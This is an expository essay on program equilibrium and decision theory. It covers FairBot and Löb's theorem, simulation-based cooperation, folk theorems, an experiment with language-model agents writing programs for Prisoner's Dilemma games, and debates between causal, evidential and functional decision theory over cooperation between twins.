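*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that one can compare with other files. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs. The concept is older than its name. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper of the same title, trace it to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

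Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The table compares it with two programs that ignore the other player's code.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Cooperates only with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperates only with copies** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

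Two copies of the third program get 2 each. If Row submits anything else, Column's program finds that the codes differ and defects, so Row gets at most 1. The copies are therefore in equilibrium in the larger game, even though cooperating is not a best response to cooperation in the original game. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because a player who replaces one still gets at most 1.

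The cooperative equilibrium is fragile because any difference in the text, even a stray comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. Looser tests of the text can be exploited. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) recalls a tournament of short programs in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a phrase that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld, a computer scientist, replies that he thinks the winner of an earlier tournament contained the right words and defected anyway.

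### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study one that they call FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

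Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Andrew Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots do. Without hints, all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

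The proof uses Löb's theorem, which can lead a proof-seeking agent to take five dollars instead of ten. □P means "P is provable". Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two programs' code, one can prove □B → A and □A → B, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. If A and B are both provable, they are therefore both true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
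3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, A ∧ B is provable.

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose the axioms prove □P → P. Gödel's methods yield a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P ("if S is provable, then P"). If S is provable, then □S → P and □S are both provable, so P is provable too. The axioms can reproduce this reasoning, so they prove □S → □P. Together with □P → P, this gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S. The axioms therefore prove S, so they also prove □S, and hence P.

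This argument doesn't require cooperation to be good for anyone because, as Oesterheld explains to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would defect against each other by the same proof. Either outcome would be self-fulfilling, and the programmer selects one by deciding which action requires a proof.

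Two FairBots are in program equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff above 2 against an opponent that never cooperates with a defector. Unlike the copy-matching program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and it can cooperate with versions that reason from somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They compare it to infecting your friends with a cold to repay the virus for not making you sicker. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and itself.

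PrudentBot's second proof needs an extra axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires the extra axiom because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues also show that PrudentBot must consider a third program to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against an unconditional cooperator. If a program acts only on proofs about how its opponent will treat it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it too. The program therefore has the same information about FairBot as about an unconditional cooperator, so it must cooperate with both.

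Even this kind of cooperation has limits. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow variants of FairBot, which require ever stronger assumptions before they cooperate. They state, without a full proof, that any program of the type they study will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest variants if it defects against unconditional defectors.

### Proofs of limited length

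FairBot as described cannot be implemented. No algorithm can determine in general whether a statement has a proof, so its search might never end. Critch studies a version that checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. He proves that two such programs cooperate with each other when k is large enough, though they defect when k is too small for any such proof.

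The ordinary version of Löb's theorem isn't enough here, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k. Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows fast enough with k. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". If one can prove that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is some threshold above which one can prove p(k) for every k. In the case of two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate when the limit is k.

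The result extends to programs that differ in more than their wording. Critch calls a program *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation can be proved in at most k + G(n) characters, where n is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

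Long searches are one practical obstacle. A player may also submit a program that is hard to prove anything about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give large neural networks as an example in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

### Cooperation by simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it. A player might therefore submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. But if both players do this, the programs never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) solves this problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the simulated move.

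When two of these programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending it. The chain therefore ends with probability 1 and contains 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate with certainty.

Suppose that Column submits this program, and that Row's program cooperates with it with probability c. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so Row expects

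2[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

An unconditional defector has c = 0 and earns 1 + 2ε, while a program that always cooperates with Column's earns 2. If ε is below one half, the payoff rises with c, so Row does best by cooperating. At ε = 0.1, defecting earns 1.2.

Players who accept this approach may still choose different programs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, finds that most of the proposed programs cooperate with one another. For example, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will cooperate, and the simulating program copies FairBot. So if the simulating program provably cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem it follows that both programs cooperate. Both also cooperate with a program that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates, its opponent will too.

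PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulating program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. PrudentBot has to accept a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least 1 − ε. The copy-matching program is the exception, because it defects against all the others and they defect against it, except when the simulating program occasionally cooperates outright.

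### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a result about which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. As Cooper and colleagues state it, payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if they are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if players can produce them with independent mixed strategies. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can limit that player. The theorem assumes restrictions on the programs that avoid problems with halting.

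For two players, the proof starts with any such payoffs and the strategies that produce them. Each player submits a program that plays its own strategy if the opponent's code is as expected, and otherwise holds the opponent down to the minimax value. A player who submits anything else gets no more than this value, so neither gains by switching. No equilibrium can give a player less, because in a two-player game each player can submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and plays a mixed strategy guaranteeing the minimax value.

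In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax value is 1. Suppose Row cooperates with probability r and Column with probability c. Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2c − r, which is at least 1 if r ≤ 2c. Column's is 1 + 2r − c, which is at least 1 if c ≤ 2r. Programs can therefore sustain any outcome in which each player cooperates at least half as often as the other.

| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Payoffs | Possible in program equilibrium? |
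|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 2, 2 | Yes |
| Never | Never | 1, 1 | Yes |
| 60% of the time | Always | 2.4, 1.2 | Yes |
| 50% of the time | Always | 2.5, 1 | Yes |
| 40% of the time | Always | 2.6, 0.8 | No |
| Never | Always | 3, 0 | No |

On a graph of the two players' payoffs, the sustainable outcomes fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). In the third row of the table, Column accepts Row's defections because if Column submitted any other program, Row's program would always defect and Column would get 1 instead of 1.2.

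In Chicken, the minimax value is 2, and two programs can sustain mutual swerving, which gives each driver 6, if each goes straight against any other program. In a correlated equilibrium with equal payoffs, the drivers get at most 5.25 each. In Matching Pennies, however, the minimax values are 0 and the payoffs sum to 0, so both players must get 0. Row can win every round in a dependency equilibrium but not in a program equilibrium, because Column can submit a program that tosses a coin whose result Row's program cannot read.

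In the larger game, a program equilibrium must therefore still give each player at least their minimax value, which is the most they can guarantee themselves. This is a weak constraint, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma it excludes only outcomes in which someone does worse than under mutual defection.

Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends Tennenholtz's theorem from programs without loops to arbitrary programs. Fortnow discounts a player's payoff more the longer the player's program runs. His equilibria include ones in which the players' moves are correlated.

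### Simulation with more than two players

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof compare code, so all the equilibria they support are fragile. Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate each other instead, and investigate how many of these equilibria such programs can recover. With three players, Oesterheld's program would have to simulate both of the others, and each of those simulations could start two more. If ε is small, the number of simulations can grow without end. At ε = 0.1, the probability that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11%.

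To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues design programs that fix the depth of simulation in advance. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, but gives them shortened versions of the sequence, so their counts are lower. The simulations then form the history of an imaginary repeated game, which a program can use to find out who defected first.

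If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax value, including payoffs from correlated play. Programs with separate random sequences can sustain fewer of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two of them hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does.

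Nobody's minimax value is above 9, so the folk theorem allows 10 each. But suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, based on a random number that is fixed within each set of simulations. Each of the other programs then has at most a 75% chance of detecting a defection, independently of the other, so they will often fail to hire a lawyer together. The first pirate can expect about 10.66 or more, rather than 10, whether they respond with lawyers or by defecting.

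Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on halting, programs that use one another's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness. This limit does not apply in games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In other games, players may have to choose between programs that sustain more outcomes and programs that tolerate differences in code.

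### Players who see less than the code

Players can sometimes sustain cooperation with much less information than each other's full code. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues let each player see only one number indicating how similar the two players are. They proved that this can allow the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and trained simple machine-learning agents to cooperate in this setting.

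For example, suppose each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the observed difference between the players does not exceed it. The observed difference is the gap between their thresholds plus a random error, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If Row lowers its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half, the gap grows to x. Column then defects with probability x, and Row with probability 2x. Row gains 1 when it defects and loses 2 when Column defects, so its expected payoff does not change. Row would be worse off if it lowered its threshold by more than one half or raised it at all.

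Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2018) considers players who may give away their intentions. If Row believes there is a probability δ that Column would notice a planned defection and defect in response, Row expects 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once δ reaches one half.

Halpern and Pass identify the strategies available to such players if each believes that the others would stay rational even if the player switched strategies. They reject a strategy only if the most it could earn is less than the least that some alternative could earn, then repeat the test on the remaining strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating could earn as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so both survive, whereas rationalizability eliminates cooperation in the first round.

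Institutions may be more transparent than people. Oesterheld mentions to Filan that governments publish constitutions and declare policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists, and that these resemble parts of a program's code. But a government can break a declared policy, so the comparison holds only to the extent that others can predict the government will follow it.

### Language models as programmers

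Language models can now read and write the kind of code these theories require. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand such code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and ran each for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then asked twelve models to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate in every round.

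The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 87.6% of the original programs correctly, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Most of the other models did much better when told to reason step by step. Programs that use random numbers were harder to predict. These models are well behind the current ones, so the scores probably understate what is now possible. However, a player in a program game needs to distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperators, and this test doesn't require that, because both always cooperate against this opponent.

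Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, the two opponents each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The programs could read each other's code, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

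One of the two games was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation but did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other two types.

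The researchers used the average payoffs to calculate how a population of the three types would evolve if the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over from any starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call such outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three types of agent, so some other program might do better against the stable population.

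The experiment also doesn't show that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs played ten rounds together, so they could reward and punish past moves without reading anything. Their use of the opponent's code was highest in the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents abandoned code analysis for simple variants of Tit for Tat. A one-shot game would be a better test, because a program could then respond to its opponent's behaviour only by examining the opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge to cooperation.

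### Choosing a program and being one

All these equilibria depend on players having accurate information about each other. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". One reason is that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code. A player who could show one program and run another would show FairBot and run a program that defects. Other players may prefer not to reveal their code at all. Oesterheld gives the example of trading firms, which usually compete in something close to a zero-sum game and do not want competitors to know how their programs work.

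The argument does not apply to twins who cannot read each other's programs. If Row replaces a cooperative program with a defector and Column's program cannot detect the change, Row gets 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium among programs, just as it is not one among moves. A defender of equilibrium could instead describe a game in which a single choice installs the same program in both twins, but that game has only one player, and its equilibrium is whichever option that player most prefers.

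Where programs can read each other, the choice of program is an ordinary decision. Suppose Row thinks Column will submit FairBot with probability q and an unconditional defector otherwise. Submitting FairBot is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q to Row, while submitting a defector is worth 1. Row's code causally affects what Column's program does, so even a causal decision theorist should submit FairBot if q is above 0.

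Now suppose that Row's program could use causal reasoning to reconsider its move while running. Column's program has already read Row's code, so nothing Row's program does now can affect Column's move, and defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. But a program that reasons this way defects, so FairBot would defect against it. A causal decision theorist should therefore submit a program that does not follow causal decision theory.

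Critch concludes from such cases that causal decision theory is not an adequate framework for algorithms that reason about each other's code. He points out that a program benefits when its opponent reads its code and predicts what it will do, which happens before the program decides to cooperate. But the example supports only the narrower conclusion that causal reasoning fails as a rule for the program to follow, since it still works well for the programmer.

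A naturalistic theory cannot consider only the programmer's choice. A programmer who selects a program from outside the game is in the same position as Alexei with his controller. Emmy is more like the program because she is part of her world, and she may never have had the chance to choose her own code. In a program equilibrium, no programmer would gain by replacing FairBot with another program, but this does not give a running program a reason to cooperate. FairBot doesn't need a reason because, as Filan remarks of the simplest cooperative programs, it applies a fixed rule and does not calculate expected utility. An agent that does calculate expected utility still needs a view of what its opponent would do if the agent defected.

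Decision theories can also disagree again when the programmers themselves are twins. If two causal decision theorists are each certain that the other will submit an unconditional defector, neither has a reason to submit anything else. Two evidential decision theorists in the same position would each treat their own choice of program as evidence of the other's and submit programs that cooperate.

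## What it means to change only one's own choice

Programs that read each other can sustain mutual cooperation because a player who switches to a defecting program also changes what the other program does. Twins who cannot read each other lack this protection, yet evidential and functional decision theorists think they can rationally cooperate too. All sides use the same payoff table but disagree about what to suppose about Column's move when Row considers changing its own.

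Suppose both players cooperate and Row considers defecting.

| What changes when Row defects | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's act alone | 2 | 3 | No |
| Row's act and Row's prediction of Column's (they always match) | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Row's act and Row's prediction of Column's (they match 70% of the time) | 1.4 | 1.6 | No |
| Row's program, which Column's program reads and responds to | 2 | 1 | Yes |

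The rules differ over α, the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and β, the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. If Column's act is held fixed at cooperation, both are 1. With perfect twins or programs like FairBot, α is 1 and β is 0. For programs, one can check β by running Column's program against a defector. For twins, an evidential theorist takes β from how often the twins of defectors cooperate, while a causal theorist asks what this twin would have done if Row had defected, so the two can agree about every frequency and still disagree about β.

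### Independence as an assumption

*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) states the usual rule as a claim about what would have happened. If Mary picks strategy S, as the other players expected, they would still have expected S had she picked T. The paper calls this assumption *strong free choice*, which means that a decision could have caused anything correlated with it. This rules out common causes. If a shared upbringing makes Row and Column both trusting, their choices are correlated though neither could have caused the other, so neither choice is free in this sense.

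Fourny (2017), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, argues that independence is an axiom and that rational players can do without it. Economists usually assume that people have rational preferences, maximise utility and act independently. Dropping the third assumption does not contradict the other two. Following Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Fourny instead assumes that others can predict a player's choice, so the choice is correlated even with what those others did earlier.

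In Fourny's example, Peter the baker can hand Mary a loaf, and she can then pay or leave without paying. Mary would rather have the bread for free, so on the usual analysis Peter foresees that she won't pay and keeps the loaf. Under Fourny's theory, Mary reasons that if she were not going to pay, Peter would have foreseen it and she would not be holding the bread, so she pays. Fourny counts honest customers as support for this theory, although customers may also pay out of habit or conscience, or because they want to come back.

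A more general approach is to make the rule part of the model, as Halpern and Pass do in their work on translucent players. They add a function that gives, for each state of the world and each strategy a player might switch to, the state that would result. Player i is then rational to play sᵢ if, for every alternative sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ, μ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, μ′),

where μ is what i believes the others are doing and μ′ is what i believes they would do if i switched to sᵢ′. Suppose the function leaves the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, so that μ′ = μ. If the players also share a belief in one another's rationality that would survive any such switch, they can play exactly the rationalizable strategies. With no restriction on the function, cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Translucent Players* (2014) builds an equilibrium concept on the same structure to explain why people cooperate.

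Halpern and Pass mainly have leaks in mind, as when one company hears that another's board plans to sue. But the inequality doesn't require Row's switch to cause the change in Column's behaviour, so an evidential theorist could use it too. A player can't learn from the theorem which function is right.

An equilibrium concept needs such a function even if it refers only to the players' actual strategies and ignores their possibly mistaken beliefs, because actual play does not determine what would follow from an act that nobody takes. Meulemans and colleagues describe Nash equilibrium as the solution concept of a theory that assumes causal decision theory and agents that are separate from their environment. Their own embedded equilibrium also requires a standard for untaken acts, though it uses a different one.

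The familiar arguments for defecting all assume that the players' choices are independent. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives three, using the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1: mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting guarantees at least 1 while cooperating might yield 0, and defecting is better whatever the other player does. Between perfect twins, however, cooperating guarantees 2. Defecting would still yield more against either move, but that comparison includes outcomes that perfect twins never reach.

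### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore defends the usual rule. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he asks what a game theorist can do in any game except make the best reply to the strategies the others have chosen. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that when his mother asked him to suppose that everybody behaved as he did, he would silently answer that he was not everybody.

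His objection to the argument from twins is that players who must act alike are not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only the two matching outcomes are possible, there is one choice, between payoffs of 2 and 1, and one player could make it alone. Anyone would take the 2, but nothing follows about two people who choose separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) refers readers to Binmore's 1994 book for an extended rebuttal of the argument from similarity.

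*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) states a related objection formally. It calls a game *over-played* if some combination of the players' choices is impossible. Such a game contradicts the assumption that the players choose independently. A game between perfect twins is over-played because one twin can never cooperate while the other defects.

One reply is that the payoffs have not changed. A lone defector would still get 3, and someone who saw only the payoff table could not tell twins from strangers. The twins lack independence, which the table does not show. A game theorist may include independence in the definition of a game, and then Binmore is right that the twins are playing something else. But they still have to choose, and the definition doesn't determine what they should choose. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, responds similarly to José Luis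 Bermúdez, who argues that the prisoners do not face Newcomb's problem because players in a strategic game by definition have no knowledge of each other's choices. Neal, who thinks that the prisoners should defect, calls this "merely a terminological dispute".

A stronger reply uses twins who match 99% of the time. All four outcomes are then possible, so the twins are still playing the original game. An evidential player still expects 1.98 from cooperating and 1.02 from defecting. To reject this case for cooperating, Binmore has to argue that Row should ignore the correlation, which is the causal theorist's position and doesn't depend on which game the twins are playing.

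Anyone who raises this objection also concedes more than Lewis would. If perfect twins face a single choice between 2 and 1, they should cooperate, but Lewis thinks a prisoner should defect however alike the two are.

Binmore also objects to the idea that players can read each other. He writes that game theorists use the term "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that people reliably reveal how they are going to act, and he points to the many newspaper reports of successful deceit. This is a good reason to doubt that the last line of the table often describes people, but it doesn't apply to programs that exchange their code.

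### Whether the link survives self-knowledge

The evidential rule works only if Row learns something about Column from its own choice. According to the tickle defence, a player who already knows her inclinations may learn nothing more by acting on them. This matters in a population Neal describes, where people who face a Prisoner's Dilemma come from several groups, some more cooperative than others, and each plays against a member of the same group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other cooperate.

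| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative group | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Uncooperative group | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Both groups together | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the cooperative group. An evidential player who doesn't know her group therefore cooperates. If she learns which group she is in, she can learn nothing more about her opponent from her choice, so she defects. Neal thinks she should defect in either case, because she cannot control which group she is in.

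Neal quotes Arif Ahmed's reply to the tickle defence. The players may share a way of deliberating whose outcome is a matter of chance. Row could then know all its beliefs, desires and passing inclinations without knowing which choice they will lead to, and could find out only by deciding. Until then, either decision would be a sign of what Column will do.

This reply seems right for copies that run the same computation on the same input. The only fact that would make Row's choice uninformative about the other copy's choice is the result of the computation, and Row reaches that result by choosing. The reply is weaker for two people who merely resemble each other, since they may choose differently at the last step.

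Even where the link remains, it may be too weak to make cooperating the better choice. In Neal's model, a player named Alice doesn't know what fraction of people like her cooperate, and her own choice is one more observation. Suppose her prior knowledge is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* people cooperate and *a* people defect. If she cooperates, her estimate of the fraction rises from 1/2 to (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1), and if she defects, it falls to *a*/(2*a* + 1). With the payoffs in this report, cooperating is better only if these estimates differ by more than 1/2, so *a* must be below 1/2. If she has seen one person cooperate and one defect, she expects 1.33 from cooperating and 1.67 from defecting. In Neal's version, where the prizes are $1 million and $1,000, she cooperates unless her prior knowledge is equivalent to at least about a thousand observations.

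Neal also describes a case in which the link survives self-knowledge and EDT gives a strange recommendation. A selfish voter knows that she is tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance has made her a liberal, but most conscientious people are conservatives. She regards her decision whether to vote as evidence of how many conscientious people will vote, but not of what anyone else will do. EDT recommends that she stay at home, even if voting takes almost no effort, because her voting would be evidence of a higher conservative turnout. An evidential theorist can accept this, but here evidential reasoning no longer matches the intuition that made cooperation between twins attractive.

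### If one's procedure had a different output

FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations, but it still lacks an account of what would follow if the agent's procedure gave a different output. The calculations in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* are easy because they take as given which acts depend on the shared procedure and how strongly, and that is the disputed question.

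The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that FDT requires supposing that a mathematical function gives a different output for an input than it actually does, which is mathematically impossible. Every statement follows from an impossible assumption, and mathematicians accept this in a proof by contradiction. If the same holds for FDT's suppositions, then if Row's procedure defected, its twin would both defect and cooperate.

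A defender can reply that Row doesn't know its output while it is deliberating. Mathematicians often work out what would follow from an unproved conjecture without concluding that every statement would follow, even if the conjecture later turns out to be false. This helps an agent that is still unsure, but there is no accepted theory of how to assign probabilities under such a supposition, and Schwarz doubts that the resulting probabilities would obey the ordinary laws of probability.

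Schwarz himself suggests a way to avoid the impossibility. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility because some possible agents choose A. If Row is the kind of agent who defects, so is its exact copy, and Row compares 1 with 2 as before. For players who are only partly alike, we must still specify which of them count as the same kind of agent.

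Schwarz also asks what else stays fixed when we suppose a different choice. Suppose a procedure cooperates with copies and refuses to pay blackmailers. If it had defected against copies, would it still have refused to pay? If not, an agent might choose its move against a copy because of what that move would imply about blackmail. Causal theorists face a similar question about what else would differ if someone had struck a match, but they can appeal to laws of nature and the order of events. FDT has no agreed counterpart to these, and this seems to be Schwarz's most damaging point.

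Schwarz illustrates where FDT's suppositions can lead with a man deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make him miserable, but he values even a miserable life highly, and he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent who already exists and declines. A defender of FDT can answer that this comparison leaves out the sons who were never born. If every father and son in a family follows the same theory, those who follow FDT get the existence they value so highly. But the man in the example already exists, and Schwarz would say that he cannot now choose whether he was born.

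Schwarz says the same of a victim who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT tells the victim to refuse, even though refusing can no longer prevent the blackmail. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Embedding or evaluation

Cooperation between twins could result from placing the agent inside the world or from how the agent evaluates its acts. The table separates these two possible causes, assuming that the players are exact copies.

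| | Causal evaluation | Non-causal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent outside the model** | Savage's Row defects | Hofstadter's superrational player cooperates |
| **Agent inside the model** | The oracle agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect | The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperate if they think a copy likely enough |

Hofstadter's player belongs outside because his argument uses only the payoff table and the assumption that both players will give the same answer, with no model of how a player arrives at one. In both rows, changing the rule of evaluation changes the move, but moving the agent into the model does not change it in either column. Meulemans and colleagues mostly compare embedded evidential agents with decoupled causal ones. That comparison changes both features at once, so it cannot by itself show which of them produces the cooperation.

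Naturalism still matters to the result because it can give the agent a reason to expect the players' choices to match. Hofstadter has to assume that the players think alike, while an embedded agent can treat this as a hypothesis about the world and learn whether it is true.

Naturalism can also change what a causal agent does. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone facing Newcomb's boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor's choice of what to put in the boxes, so Neal concludes that even CDT recommends taking one box.

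The same reasoning works in the Prisoner's Dilemma if Column simulates Row and copies the simulated move. Suppose Row thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real Row, and cares about the real Row's payoff either way. Cooperating gains 2 if Row is the simulation and loses 1 if it is not, an average gain of 0.5, so a causal Row cooperates. An agent outside the world could not be unsure whether it was the simulation. But ordinary twins don't simulate each other, so each knows that its move has no effect on the other's, whichever twin it is, and a causal twin still defects.

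### What is verbal and what is not

Whether twins are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and whether a twin who defects has deviated "unilaterally" both depend on how we define those terms. Both sides agree about what each kind of twin will do and earn once the twins' situation is fully described.

Some of the remaining disagreement is factual. Researchers could measure how often people or programs still make the same choice after thinking carefully about the game, and whether their own reasons already predict their choices. Cooperation rates alone would be less informative. Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play, while two surveys of public goods experiments found that about 90% end up contributing nothing. Binmore thinks these subjects learned that defecting earns them more, and he may be right. But evidential players would also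 stop cooperating if they learned that their opponents' choices had little connection with their own.

A good theory of logical counterfactuals would settle whether FDT gives definite advice, but not whether the advice is right. Schwarz could accept the theory and still think that FDT answers the wrong question. Comparing payoffs doesn't show that the advice is right either. An engineer who builds two copies for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should make them cooperate, but each copy can still ask whether it would do better by defecting. Schwarz notes that the engineer could instead build causal agents who care about each other. If each copy valued the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 4 if the other cooperated and 3 if it defected, while defecting would be worth 3 or 2. Both would then cooperate without any new decision theory, but their payoffs would no longer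 be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Fourny compares independence to Euclid's parallel axiom, which one can accept or replace, with different but equally consistent geometries as the result. He wants the two theories of choice to complement each other, because some players treat their choices as independent and others do not. That is reasonable for predicting how people will play, but it is less help to a player facing a twin, who can make only one move and needs a reason to prefer one axiom to the other.

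## Which equilibrium the players reach

Two players who agree about what to hold fixed when one of them deviates may still not know how to play Chicken. Its three Nash equilibria give Row payoffs of 7, 4.67 and 2, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favor any of them. Showing that every decision theory must lead to an equilibrium therefore gives Row very little guidance on whether to swerve. Game theorists call the choice among equilibria *equilibrium selection*.

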